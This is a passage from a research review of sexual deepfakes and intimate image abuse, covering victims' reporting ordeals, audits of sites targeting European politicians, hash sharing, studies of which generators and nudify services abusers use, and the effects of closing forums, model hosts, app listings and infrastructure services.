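An audit that uses invented women cannot show what reporting is like for a real woman. In *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Americans between April and August 2025, for an average of 106 minutes each. Five had been minors when the abuse happened. The cases dated from 2011 to 2024 and mostly involved real photographs. All the interviews took place before platforms had to meet the 48-hour deadline.

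Three of the 13 were able to stop reporting within a day. Seven took from several months to two or three years, two were still reporting, and one gave no figure. The researchers recruited partly through an advocacy group that supports victims, so difficult cases are probably over-represented. They also spoke only to people who had begun a report, which leaves out those who gave up before that.

Several participants had to report the same thing repeatedly. One made daily reports of an account that was impersonating them and asked 10 or 15 friends to report it too. Instagram eventually disabled the account for three days. Another filled in Google's removal form four to six times, about every two or three days, because the sites hosting the photographs put them back up after each removal. That participant no longer had the pictures and had to find and screenshot them on the abusive site before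 each report.

A 48-hour deadline would not have solved this. If a picture reappears 24 hours after each removal, and the platform takes the full 48 hours to act on each new report, people can see it two days out of every three. Hash matching on the hosting site would not have helped either, because the site's operators were reposting the pictures themselves. A search engine that checked hashes could have kept the pictures out of its results without requiring a new form for each repost.

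Delays in removing a picture did the most damage just after it was posted. In the two weeks after one woman's photograph appeared on Tumblr, people shared and downloaded it many times, and copies spread to other sites. She and others wanted platforms to hide a picture as soon as someone reports it and review it afterwards, but most platforms review it before hiding it. Harlan and colleagues also criticise platforms that hide a reported picture only from the person who reported it, who then believes it is gone while everyone else can still see it.

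Participants who tried to protect themselves sometimes made reporting harder. One blocked a man who was threatening her on Reddit and then could not report him. On Discord, she deleted his messages because she could not bear to see them, and so lost the evidence the form required. When she reported an abuser on Discord, moderators banned her for "unsafe activity", and she told Reddit less as a result. Thirteen interviews are too few to show how common such experiences are, but they reveal faults that a platform could fix without new technology, for example by keeping a copy of deleted messages for a later report.

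### Searching for 720 politicians

Agora Digital, a German policy group, studied people who may not know that there is anything to report. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament between 26 and 30 September 2026. They chose sites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked pictures of celebrities or voyeuristic photographs. They used Google's search tools and did not download any images.

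The search turned up 50 members. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. The findings varied widely in seriousness, and one person could fall into several categories.

| What the search found | Members |
|---|---|
| Manipulated sexual imagery that was still online | 8 |
| A page about the member with a link to an AI tool for making such images | 22 |
| A page under the member's name, source pictures or a forum request | 11 |
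| A search result whose content was no longer findable | 37 |
| A search result from a site that authorities had shut down | 26 |

Only the eight members in the first row had confirmed images online. All eight are women, and they make up about 3% of the women in the Parliament. Some of the other results may never have led to an image, because sites sometimes use politicians' names to attract visitors from search engines. But the method could find only pages that Google had indexed under the member's name, so it would miss unlabelled pictures and anything in a private group. Neither eight nor 50 is therefore a reliable count of the members depicted in such images.

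The links to AI tools may be the most worrying result, because those pages put a politician's portrait and biography next to a tool for undressing her, so a visitor does not have to look for a photograph. They may contain no synthetic image yet, in which case there is nothing for a hash to match.

Shultz and colleagues write that most harm occurs on small sites, often outside the European Union. Their audit cannot establish this because it searched only such sites, and the Grok episode took place on one of the world's largest platforms. But the audit does show a gap in European law, which requires only very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks, including gender-based violence. A small site only has to respond to notices, with no fixed deadline, and an anonymous operator abroad may ignore them.

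Search engines could have removed some of these results easily. Authorities seized one of the sites, CFAKE, in June, but Google still returned results from it for 10 members nearly four months later. European data protection law gives people a right to have results removed, but only for one address and one person at a time. Shultz and colleagues propose that search engines drop a whole site once authorities have seized it, which would require one decision and no reports from victims.

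### One report for many platforms

Ofcom and SWGfL argue that hash sharing relieves victims of most of this work. Ofcom's Jess Smith told ITV News that "you need to report it once", after which every site in scope can receive the hash, according to STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*. SWGfL's chief executive, David Wright, stresses that a hash can block a picture before anyone shares it, which no takedown system can do for someone facing a threat.

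Without hash matching, victims have to report every copy separately. The American support organisation RAINN tells them to report each place where a picture appears. Suppose ten people repost a picture, six on partner platforms and four on small sites outside the scheme. With reports alone, the victim has to find ten posts and fill in ten forms. If the picture's hash was already on the list and all six copies on partner platforms match, she has only four left to report. That number falls further as more platforms join.

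However, it applies mainly to new uploads. StopNCII's *FAQ* tells people whose pictures are already online to report them to the platforms first, then add the hash for future protection. NCMEC also warns that platforms may have limited means of removing older posts. "Once" therefore describes the best case, in which the victim acts before the picture spreads.

Two women whose former partners had abused and secretly filmed them told ITV News that the rules do not help people who do not know that images exist. One of them, Zoe Watts, is in touch with many women who now feel they have to search the internet for pictures of themselves. Their cases concern real recordings, but someone shown in a synthetic image can also be unaware of it, since she was not present when the abuser made it. Ofcom conceded in the same ITV News report that compliance by technology companies was "not where we would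 want it to be".

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because hash sharing reduces the work after an image is found, and survivors object mostly to the work of finding it. In the formula, Ofcom's rules raise p, the share of uploads that reach participating platforms. Survivors are describing a low f, the share of images that victims or moderators find. With the earlier illustrative values, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 would increase the share of views prevented from 10.8% to 17.3%. If f were only 0.1, that share would drop to 4.3% even with the higher p.

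Platforms could raise f themselves by sharing a hash whenever they confirm and remove an intimate image. The victim would not need a copy of the file, and every partner would receive the hash of an image that one moderator had found. The UK Safer Internet Centre lists this kind of sharing as a priority for 2026. Shultz and colleagues also want regulators to search for such material on their own initiative. Neither measure would make sites that exist to publish these images take part.

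### Lawful pictures that platforms remove

A system that removes pictures quickly on request will sometimes remove the wrong ones. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative supports removing intimate images but regards the Take It Down Act as open to abuse because it has no safeguard against false complaints. The Act also protects platforms from claims over anything they remove in good faith, which could leave someone who posted a lawful picture with no remedy. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the result is a "shoot first, ask questions never" approach. She worries most about trans people, sex workers who publish their own pictures, and political speech.

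A simple calculation shows how strong the incentive to remove pictures could be. Suppose a platform loses $1 in goodwill and business when it removes a lawful picture, and has a 1% chance of receiving the $53,088 penalty when it wrongly leaves an abusive one up. The expected penalty is then about $531, so removal is cheaper whenever the moderator thinks the report has more than about a 1 in 530 chance of being true. If the chance of a penalty is only 1 in 10,000, the expected penalty falls to $5.31, and the platform would leave the picture up unless the report had at least a 16% chance of being true. The $1 figure is invented, but the comparison holds for other values. A platform that expects no enforcement has little reason to remove anything. Pfefferkorn expects the FTC to go easy on companies close to the administration, X in particular. If so, some platforms would remove too much and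 others too little under the same law.

One of the 13 interviews describes removal on a much larger scale. The woman whose photograph had spread from Tumblr spent years trying to get it off the site and was preparing a lawsuit when Congress passed a 2018 law making platforms liable for aiding sex trafficking. Tumblr responded by removing all nudity, which took down her picture along with the nude pictures other people had posted willingly. She and several other participants valued being able to share sexual pictures by choice, and Qiwei and colleagues describe the blanket ban as a collective punishment.

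Hash lists carry the same risk, since a false entry can affect every partner at once. SWGfL reports no evidence that anyone has misused StopNCII and no complaints from partners about false matches. That is reassuring but not strong evidence, because SWGfL never sees the pictures and depends on platforms to notice and report errors. The British draft rules require a person to review the first match with an unverified hash. The American Act has no such requirement, so a careful platform has to add the review itself and complete it within the 48 hours.

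### Encrypted messages and private groups

Neither StopNCII nor NCMEC's service works on encrypted platforms, because the company has no readable picture to hash. Messaging services may still have duties under the Take It Down Act; Orrick expects enforcers to treat them as covered. But a removal request must contain enough information to find the picture, and a victim who is not in the chat usually cannot supply it. Indicator notes that many synthetic intimate images circulate in private groups as disappearing messages.

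An encrypted messaging app could check a picture against the hash list on the sender's phone before encrypting it. This would catch known images without giving the company a readable copy of every message. However, software would inspect everyone's private pictures, and whoever controls the list could add hashes of other material they wanted to block. If a picture is shared in a group chat, a member can take a screenshot and give it to the victim, who can hash it. The hash will not remove the picture from the chat, but it may stop a member from posting the same picture on a partner platform.

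## Studies of which generators abusers use

The estimate of what refusals can prevent depended on s, the share of synthetic intimate images that people would make on services that refuse. Measuring s requires knowing which generators people use, but abusive images rarely come with that information. The 4chan study by Cui and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to find out.

### Forty-one days on one board

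From 27 January to 8 March 2026, the researchers collected 3,661 threads from a board where users posted photographs of people and asked others to sexualise them. The threads contained 80,366 posts and 49,874 images and videos. Many of these were harmless source photographs, memes or authentic sexual pictures, so the researchers passed the still images through a chain of programs:

1. A nudity classifier discarded everything that was not sexually explicit.
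2. Hive AI, a commercial detector, estimated whether each remaining image was AI-generated. Images that scored above 0.5 counted as synthetic scenes.
3. The researchers' own detector searched the images that Hive had classed as real for photographs in which only the clothed areas had changed.
4. Two copies of Google's Gemini model, one checking the other, decided whether the person was a celebrity.

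The researchers moved the videos straight to the last step. They had watched 200 and found that more than 98% were AI-made sexual content, so they counted all 8,203. The total was 24,105 synthetic intimate files, nearly half of everything people had posted.

Mistakes early in the chain affect the later results. The nudity classifier may have discarded bikini edits, which chatbots are more likely to produce than explicit scenes, so the results may understate the role of chatbots. The detector for edited photographs made no mistakes on its 42 test pictures, but its true error rate could still be as high as 7%.

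Hive also suggested which generator had made each file. The researchers did not use these suggestions for edited photographs.

| Kind of file | Number | Most common generators | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic scenes | 13,539 | Stable Diffusion family 42.4%, Flux 15.3% | 42.3% |
| Videos | 8,203 | Wan 66.5%, Hunyuan 7.3% | 26.2% |
| Edited photographs | 2,363 | Not attributed | – |

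All the generators named in the table are open-weight. The paper's abstract gives 42.7% for Stable Diffusion instead of 42.4%, and describes it as a share of images in general, although it is a share of the synthetic scenes only. When edited photographs are included, Hive traced 36% of the still images to Stable Diffusion. The four families together account for about 57% of all 24,105 files.

The written results do not give a separate share for hosted services. If Hive's attributions are right, services running other models made at most 42.3% of the scenes and 26.2% of the videos. The real shares are probably much lower, because these figures also include less common open models and files that Hive could not attribute reliably. Cui and colleagues saw only a few cases of someone getting a sexual image from a general-purpose service that restricts such images.

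Refusals may also partly explain a low share for hosted services, since the researchers began collecting data 13 days after X announced its limits on Grok's edits of real people.

### How software identifies a generator, and how it errs

Attribution software such as Hive recognises a generator by the faint traces it leaves in a picture. Hive returns a list of candidate generators with a confidence score for each, and Cui and colleagues took the highest-scoring one. For each video, they ran Hive on five random frames and took the majority answer.

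Such a program can only choose from the generators it was built to recognise. It may attribute a picture from any other generator to the one it most resembles, and the researchers accepted the top candidate even when its score was low. Recompression and resizing weaken the traces a generator leaves, and heavy fine-tuning may change them. If someone makes a still image with one model and animates it with another, the program will probably attribute the video only to the second.

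Attribution errors distort small shares the most. Suppose hosted services made 5% of the files on a board and the software wrongly assigned one in twenty of the others to them. The measured share for hosted services would nearly double, to almost 10%, while the share for open models would fall only from 95% to about 90%.

Cui and colleagues do not report testing Hive's attributions on files of known origin, but two other findings broadly support them. They collected 4,216 links to fine-tuned models that users had shared, of which 35.9% were to models built on Stable Diffusion XL and 29.5% to models built on Flux. Three quarters of the videos lasted between 5.06 and 8.06 seconds, and Wan's standard examples produce videos of 5.06 seconds (81 frames at 16 frames a second). Other video generators have similar defaults, so the lengths are weaker evidence for Wan in particular.

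Even a correct attribution identifies the model but not the computer it ran on. An image from a nudify app that uses Stable Diffusion carries Stable Diffusion's traces, just like one that a hobbyist made at home. Wan is also available as a paid hosted service. The 57% may therefore include files that a company chose to make when it could have refused.

### Who asked and who answered

Cui and colleagues classified 55.8% of the people depicted as non-celebrities (53.5% in images and 60.3% in videos). Their classifier, Gemini, was right for 88% of 100 test images. If all its errors went in one direction, the true share could be from about 44% to 68%. They instructed Gemini to name a celebrity only when very confident, so it probably misclassified minor celebrities as non-celebrities more often than the reverse.

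The researchers compare their result with 4.7% in earlier work and conclude that abusers have shifted from celebrities to ordinary people. The comparison is weak because the large deepfake site in that earlier work allowed only celebrities as targets, so few private individuals would appear there whatever abusers wanted.

The requests are better evidence of what people want. Of 16,876 requests, 74.8% were about someone who was not a celebrity. In *High risk, small platforms*, Oehmig (2026) analysed 7,616 4chan posts about making such images. ISD's *4chan as origin point for dissemination of non-consensual intimate imagery* quotes her as finding many requests about "family members, friends, colleagues, bosses".

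The choice of generator varied with the target. Stable Diffusion XL made 36.4% of celebrity images but only 18.2% of the others. The researchers attribute this to the many adapters that people have already made for particular celebrities. Among the shared models that their publishers described as sexual, 864 depicted a specific person, and nearly all of those people were famous women. Wan, which needs only one starting photograph, was slightly more common in videos of private individuals (70.7%) than of celebrities (61.0%).

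Most requests came from people who could not make the images themselves. By comparing faces, the researchers matched about 23% of requests to an answer. The people who answered were a much smaller group. Sixty-one users who posted under a name and shared at least five files each made 4,981 files, or 21% of the total. The most prolific made 780, and the top ten made about 3,260, or 14% of all files on the board. But 91% of posts were anonymous, so the remaining 79% of files could have come from thousands of people or from a few dozen.

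These named producers also increased demand. The five threads with the most requests were all theirs, and requests peaked when the most prolific producer opened a new one. Some offered paid commissions elsewhere, and some asked for the target's name and her relationship to the requester. Seventeen of the 61 gave others technical advice. A generator's refusal would not have stopped this group, because they already had the models and knew how to use them.

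The board is a poor sample of abusers in general because its images came mostly from skilled volunteers who worked for an audience. A pupil who pays a nudify app for an image of a classmate does not need a volunteer, and may show the result only to friends in a private chat. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe images from private communities or commercial nudify services. The people who requested images on the board may resemble casual abusers more closely, but the study measured which tools the volunteers used.

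4chan closed the board in May 2026. According to Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn*, users of the site's technology board have since circulated dozens of image-generation guides that list both open-source and commercial tools. The guides rarely mention real people, but they attract replies from users who want to make synthetic intimate images. Some people who used to ask for images may therefore be learning to make them.

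### Almost 35,000 models of real people

Counting model downloads avoids having to guess where a picture came from. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched the model-sharing site Civitai for models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439, of which 80% were tagged as adapters. The models were downloaded 14.9 million times between the site's launch in November 2022 and the end of 2024, an average of 433 downloads each.

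The researchers also labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face by hand. They found that 810 (7%) of the Stable Diffusion variants and 1,271 (29%) of the Flux variants depicted an identifiable person. Women were the subjects of 96% of these models. Uploads of celebrity models jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 a month by December.

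As on 4chan, a few people accounted for a large share of the activity. Half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one model each, while one had shared 975.

The "celebrity" tag was applied loosely. More than 1,000 of the models had tags linking the person to Instagram, and at least one depicted a woman with fewer than 10,000 followers there. The count misses models without the "celebrity" tag. It also misses privately shared models, which probably include most of those depicting classmates and colleagues.

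The download figures cannot show how many abusive images came from these models. Some users want an actor's face for a harmless film poster, and some never run the file, while others may make thousands of sexual images with it. Only 14.5% of the models were tagged "sexy" and 0.2% "nude", but Civitai's rules forbade sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid such words. Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, for ethical reasons, but they do establish that many ready-made likenesses are available for open-weight models.

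### What nudify sites sell

Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, examined tools that require no skill. In July 2024 they went through 20 nudify websites, recording each screen a customer would see from the home page to the attempt to delete an account. Two researchers coded the first ten sites separately and agreed closely. The team uploaded no photographs, so the results describe what the sites advertised and may overstate what the sites could do.

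Nineteen of the 20 sites specialised in images of women. Half said that the user needed the consent of the person depicted, though only seven of those said so outside the terms of service, and none of the sites checked for consent. Eighteen offered automatic undressing, nine could place the person in a sexual scene, and five could change her clothes. At the cheapest paid tier, images cost between $0.06 and $1.00 each and averaged $0.31. One site instead had a person edit the images with AI tools, for $20 each.

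Many of the sites mentioned that they were built on open-source models. This is more direct evidence than the usual inference from timing and cost, although these claims may be marketing. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) also counts more than 200 nudify services built on open-source models.

Five of the 20 sites also let other businesses sell their service under a different name, for between $20 and $299. Several sites with different designs may therefore send their customers' photographs to the same generator, so counting websites is a poor way to estimate the number of generators.

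App customers seem to find generators differently from users of specialist forums. ISD found that the ten busiest nudify sites received 5.8 million visits from social networks in three months. YouTube accounted for 1.82 million of these and X for 1.3 million. Discord, where some deepfake communities gather, accounted for fewer than 50,000.

Freelancers also sell AI-made sexual content. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 such offers on a large freelance site, 83% of which included features that could produce deepfakes. Some sellers would train a sexually explicit model on request. Over half of the sellers aimed their work at OnlyFans, so some of it may involve invented characters or performers who agreed to it. In other cases, a customer with no technical skill can pay for a custom open-weight model, much as a 4chan user could request a picture.

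### What investigators of child abuse material find

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, can lawfully examine images that academic researchers cannot. In December 2025, its analysts found 202 custom models on one dark-web forum, some of which reproduced the likenesses of known victims, according to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026).

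The analysts sometimes have better evidence of an image's origin than Hive's estimate, because a file's metadata can list the model, software and adapters used to make it. Offenders can delete this metadata, so the files that still have it may come mostly from careless users.

IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that many more open-source video models became available that year, and that the count depends on what the public reports and where analysts look. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the latest figures for still images, with 6,310 in the first half of 2026 compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

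Better recognition of synthetic material could also explain part of the growth. Euronews' *Infinite violations AI fuels surge in extreme child abuse imagery report finds* (2026) reports that analysts label an image as AI-made if it contains obvious mistakes, the victim says it is AI, or its creator has explained how AI was used. Obvious mistakes become rarer as generators improve, so the counts are likely to miss the most realistic images.

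IWF's findings also concern tools other than open-weight models. Nudify apps are among the tools that worry it most, and IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* describes subscription platforms that gave customers ready-made models of children. The platforms' operators handled the requests and could have refused them. None of these publications breaks down the images by the kind of tool that made them.

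### Casual makers and young people

Surveys of people who have made such images could fill the largest gap, but the figures that researchers often cite do not measure how many young people have made one. Hawkins and colleagues cite findings that 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of somebody connected with their school, and that 13% of British teenagers had experienced a sexually explicit deepfake. Hundreds of pupils can hear about a single image, so even a large percentage is compatible with very few makers.

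A useful survey would ask people anonymously whether they had made a sexual image of a real person, which tool they used, and whether another tool had refused first. The last answer would also help estimate how often people switch tools after a refusal. People may not admit to a crime, and some would not know which model an app runs. But they would know whether they had used an app, a chatbot or software on their own computer, which matters more for deciding who could have refused.

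For now, the best evidence on casual makers comes from traffic data and public chatbots. Grok was the extreme case, but Ding and colleagues cite Wired's reporting that people had also used ChatGPT and Gemini to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis. Both chatbots refused every request in the later Reuters test, so either their filters had improved or the users had found requests that the reporters did not try.

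On a rough comparison, the 4chan board may account for only a small share of all synthetic intimate images. It produced about 17,600 synthetic intimate files per 30 days. The nudify sites in ISD's count had 40.1 million unique visitors a month, though people who used several sites may have been counted more than once. If only one visitor in a thousand made a single image, the sites would produce about 40,000 images a month, more than twice the board's output. The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented, and no count of the sites' images has been published.

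### Open-weight models and requests that nobody can refuse

The studies agree that skilled makers rely on open-weight models, and that people without those skills can turn to apps, chatbots and willing volunteers. No study gives the share of all abuse that each accounts for. Such figures would also have to separate what kind of model made an image from whether a company handled the request, which are easy to confuse. In the following mix, again invented, these two questions have different answers.

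| Who makes the images | Share of images | Kind of model | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled users on their own computers | 20% | Open-weight | Nobody |
| Customers of nudify apps | 50% | Open-weight, run by the app's operator | The operator, who does not want to |
| Users of general chatbots | 30% | The company's own | The company |

In this example, 70% of images come from open-weight models, yet companies handle 80% of the requests. A detector like Hive would find the 70% figure. Refusals could still work for the 50% of images that are made with open-weight models through apps, because an operator receives every photograph and could be prosecuted or cut off from payments. Voluntary refusals by chatbot companies reach only the 30% of images that don't come from open-weight models, which is the value of s.

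If skilled users instead made 60% of the images, the apps 30% and chatbots 10%, perfect refusals by every chatbot company could prevent at most a tenth of them. The existing studies cannot rule out either mix, but they suggest that s is close to zero for the producers on 4chan and much higher for people who would try only the chatbot they already use.

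## Studies of what happens when sites, models and apps are removed

When nobody can refuse a request for an image, companies and authorities can still remove things the abuser relies on, such as a forum, a model file or a nudify app. How much this helps depends on displacement, the share of the lost activity that reappears elsewhere. If a forum with 100 new images a week closes and other forums gain 60 a week as a result, displacement is 60% and the total falls by 40 images a week.

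It is hard to tell which changes the closure caused. Other forums might have gained 30 images that week anyway, so simply comparing activity before and after the closure can give a badly wrong estimate of its effect.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

The synthetic control method estimates what would have happened without an event by combining data on things the event should not have affected. Suppose a pornography site has a section for synthetic intimate images and two other sections, X and Y. The table shows invented weekly post counts before and after a rival site closes.

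| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | After the closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section for synthetic images | 100 | 110 | 105 | 150 |
| Section X | 80 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Section Y | 120 | 120 | 120 | 140 |
| Half of X plus half of Y | 100 | 110 | 105 | 120 |

An equal mix of X and Y matches the first section exactly in the three weeks before the closure. After the closure, the mix reaches 120 posts a week and the real section reaches 150, so the estimated effect is 30 posts a week. Comparing 150 with the earlier average of 105 would give an estimate of 45, but 15 of those posts come from growth across the whole site.

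With more sections, a program searches for the weights that give the best match before the event. The expected number of posts in week t is

ŷ_t = Σ w_j · y_jt

where y_jt is the number of posts in comparison section j, and the weights w_j are zero or more and add up to 1.

To see whether a gap could be due to chance, researchers repeat the calculation for each comparison section as if the event had affected that one instead. For every section, they divide the average squared gap after the event by the average squared gap before it. If the affected section has the highest ratio among all 27 sections, the p-value is 1/27, or about 0.037. With only ten sections, the p-value cannot be lower than 0.1, however large the effect.

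The method assumes that, without the event, the numbers of posts in the sections would have kept rising and falling together. A new image generator could break that assumption by increasing posts only in the section for synthetic images.

### Three forums after MrDeepFakes closed

On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, making it almost certain to become law. A week later MrDeepFakes, the best-known site for synthetic intimate images, shut down permanently, saying that a "critical service provider" had withdrawn for good. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the vote and the closure as one event because they came too close together to separate.

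The researchers followed three other sites for 48 weeks, from November 2024 to the end of September 2025, including 23 weeks after the vote. Site A was a large forum with a section for fakes of well-known adults. Site B was an older imageboard where users tagged their own posts. The third was a 4chan board for sexual requests. Of the 1,000 opening posts the researchers read on the 4chan board, 86.1% asked for a synthetic intimate image, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

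The table shows the average weekly difference from the synthetic control after the vote. A new contributor is someone who had posted nothing in the previous two months.

| Section and measure | Weekly difference | Rank of its ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan requests, posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |
| Site A fakes, posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Site A fakes, new contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
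| Site B "AI-generated", posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Site B "AI-generated", new contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Site B "Fakes", posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Site B "Celebrities", posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |

Five of the seven measures rose well above the expected level, and the other two did not change significantly. Over the 23 weeks, Site A had about 17,000 more posts than expected, more than a fifth of all posts in its fakes section during the study. The extra posts made up about 15% of posts on the 4chan board and about 5% of posts tagged "AI-generated" on Site B.

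The 4chan result is the least certain of the five. Its p-value is 0.1, the lowest possible with ten boards, which means a result that strong would occur by chance one time in ten. The whole site had also been offline from 14 to 25 April, so the event happened just as users were returning.

### Migration or growth

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure of MrDeepFakes mainly moved activity between sites. They show convincingly that neither event caused a visible drop in activity on the three sites, but their evidence that users moved there from MrDeepFakes is weaker.

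The rise is too large to be explained by MrDeepFakes' regular contributors moving to other sites. An earlier count that the researchers cite found 48,734 posts with media on MrDeepFakes, or about 134 a week over its seven years, while Site A alone gained 737 a week. MrDeepFakes may have been busier near the end, and some people who had only watched there may have started posting elsewhere. But if its regular contributors caused the whole increase, they must have posted more than five times as often as before.

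The timing on Site A is also a problem, because posts began to diverge from the synthetic control in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. The researchers reran the analysis with a start date of 16 March, the date of a British deadline for assessing the risk of illegal content. The average gap barely changed, at 763 posts a week, but the ratio of squared gaps rose from 79 to 635 because the weeks in which the gap was already opening no longer counted as part of the "before" period.

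Users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to the British one. A simpler explanation is that interest in AI-made images was growing faster than interest in other pornography. The fakes section had been below its synthetic control in November and December, so it was already catching up before either law mattered. IWF noted that many more open video models became available in 2025, and better tools would increase posts in the fakes section without affecting the comparison sections. The chance test cannot rule this out, because none of the comparison sections was about AI.

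On Site B, the closest match to what MrDeepFakes offered is the "Fakes" tag, for pictures altered to look like someone else. It showed no significant change. The increase came under "AI-generated", a tag that may include invented people. This looks more like general growth than migration, although users choose their own tags and may have avoided "Fakes" once the law was in the news.

The study also provides little evidence about the Take It Down Act's rules for platforms, because its data end almost eight months before the FTC began enforcing the 48-hour takedown duty in May 2026. The researchers saw no sign of takedowns on any of the sites, but platforms did not yet have to carry them out. Site A, which appears to ignore removal requests, would be a good place to test whether enforcement makes a difference.

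Other closures have had similar results. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research on two American sex-advertising sites that closed in 2018, around the time new federal laws passed. Within months, advertisements and visits had risen on offshore sites. MrDeepFakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum. But Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also cite studies in which bans reduced activity on the platform that imposed them, so displacement is not always complete.

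None of these counts measures views. If a post moves from a famous site to an obscure one, fewer people may see it, which would leave the person depicted somewhat better off even if the number of posts stayed the same.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Removing a model file interferes with making images, so it acts one step earlier than closing a forum. Medeiros and colleagues classify model hosts and file-sharing services as secondary participants, which supply the forums without taking part in the abuse. Cui and colleagues likewise want moderators to act on shared model links and technical guides as well as images.

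Civitai, the largest site for such files, tightened its rules in April 2025 and banned models of real people that spring. It was also losing its ability to take card payments. It paused them on 23 May and turned to cryptocurrency. 404 Media later reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, a general site for sharing AI models.

Hawkins and colleagues had counted 34,439 celebrity models on Civitai at the end of 2024, so the 5,000 known re-uploads equal about one in seven of them. That share doesn't measure displacement, because the re-uploads could satisfy most of the demand if users saved the most popular models first, and other copies survive on private computers and in archives. The ban probably did most to protect people whose models few users had downloaded, since there may be no saved copies to re-upload.

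The ban also made these models harder for newcomers to find. Before it, someone could search Civitai for a name, look at sample pictures and download a file. Afterwards, they had to hear about a copy somewhere else. But a growing number of tools need only one photograph, which makes such models less necessary, and banning the models doesn't affect those tools.

In tests by a European watchdog, seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face undressed a woman in response to a plain request (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). Only 3% of the tools had any moderation. A ban on models of named people would not remove these tools, because they take the likeness from the user's photograph.

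### App stores

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project reported 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress women. Together they had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue, or about 17 cents per download. Most of the downloads were probably for something else, since many photo editors and face-swap apps can be misused this way. The download count reflects how many people had such a tool on their phones, which is far more than the number who abused it.

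Both stores deleted most of the apps. ISD searched the stores again in March with common terms for nudify apps and still found many. In June the same searches returned nothing.

That is a real change for a teenager who searches a store for such a term. The tools may still be available, though, because an app can drop the word "undress" from its description and keep the function. ISD saw forum users and blogs recommending ordinary-looking editors for this purpose, and Gangwar described a network of more than 400 disguised apps. Britain's Online Safety Act only partly covers app stores. To find disguised apps, stores would have to test what an app does with a photograph of an invented person, and repeat the test after each update.

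Telegram removes nudify bots only after someone complains. Journalists have reported these bots to it for years, and new ones soon replace those it deletes. Some bots' descriptions link to a backup or to the operator's website, so existing customers need only one extra click if the bot disappears.

### Hosting, domain names and certificates

A website depends on several companies, any of which could refuse to serve it. A registrar sells it a domain name, a host stores its files, and a delivery network passes them to visitors and absorbs attacks. A certificate authority issues the certificate that lets browsers open an encrypted connection.

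Few studies examine what happens when sites, models and apps are removed. An audit cited by Ding and colleagues found that 62 of 85 nudify sites used Amazon or Cloudflare. In September 2026 Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale published *The Backbone of Abuse*, a study of sites that show synthetic intimate images. They started with 400 web addresses and found 88 sites hosting such images, according to Cole's *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds* (2026). Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) gives the counts for the 38 sites dedicated to such images. The table lists these counts beside ISD's figures for sites that sell nudify tools.

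| Supplier | 181 nudify sites (ISD) | 38 dedicated image sites (Morgan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, delivery | 104 sites (58%) | 34 of 54 suppliers identified |
| Google, certificates | 58% of sites | 31 sites (82%) |
| Namecheap, domain names | 65 sites (36%) | 13 sites (34%) |

The two kinds of site depend on mostly the same companies. Another 28 of ISD's nudify sites used the host Vercel, so about three quarters relied on either Cloudflare or Vercel.

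How much a refusal would disrupt a site depends on which service is withdrawn. A site can replace a free certificate within minutes through an automated system. Losing a delivery network exposes the site to attacks and reveals which company stores its files, so victims can complain to that company too. Losing the domain name may disrupt a site the most, because just over half of visits to the ten busiest nudify sites are direct. Regular customers would have to find the new address, and the site would have to regain its place in search results.

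Operators prepare for such losses. Among 28 sites that ISD examined closely, at least 12 groups of domains had identical site icons, which suggests that each group had a common operator. Some sites redirected customers to one another. ISD therefore expects that lasting disruption would require several suppliers to act together. Acting against all of an operator's sites at once would also help, since removing one leaves the others open.

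ISD has no evidence that the suppliers knew what these customers were doing. Google told Cole that it could not investigate without the sites' addresses. WordPress objected that it publishes free software that anyone can install, and that it cannot control the sites that use it. Farid replied that the related company WordPress.com does host sites.

But suppliers can act on this kind of information when they choose to. Novaknown cites Cloudflare's report for the first half of 2025, which lists 1,475 terminations involving child sexual abuse material and no voluntary terminations of domains. After WIRED asked in 2024 about login buttons on nudify sites, Discord and Apple closed developer accounts connected to them. Researchers often withhold site names to avoid advertising the sites, which is sensible, but they could send the lists privately to the companies involved.

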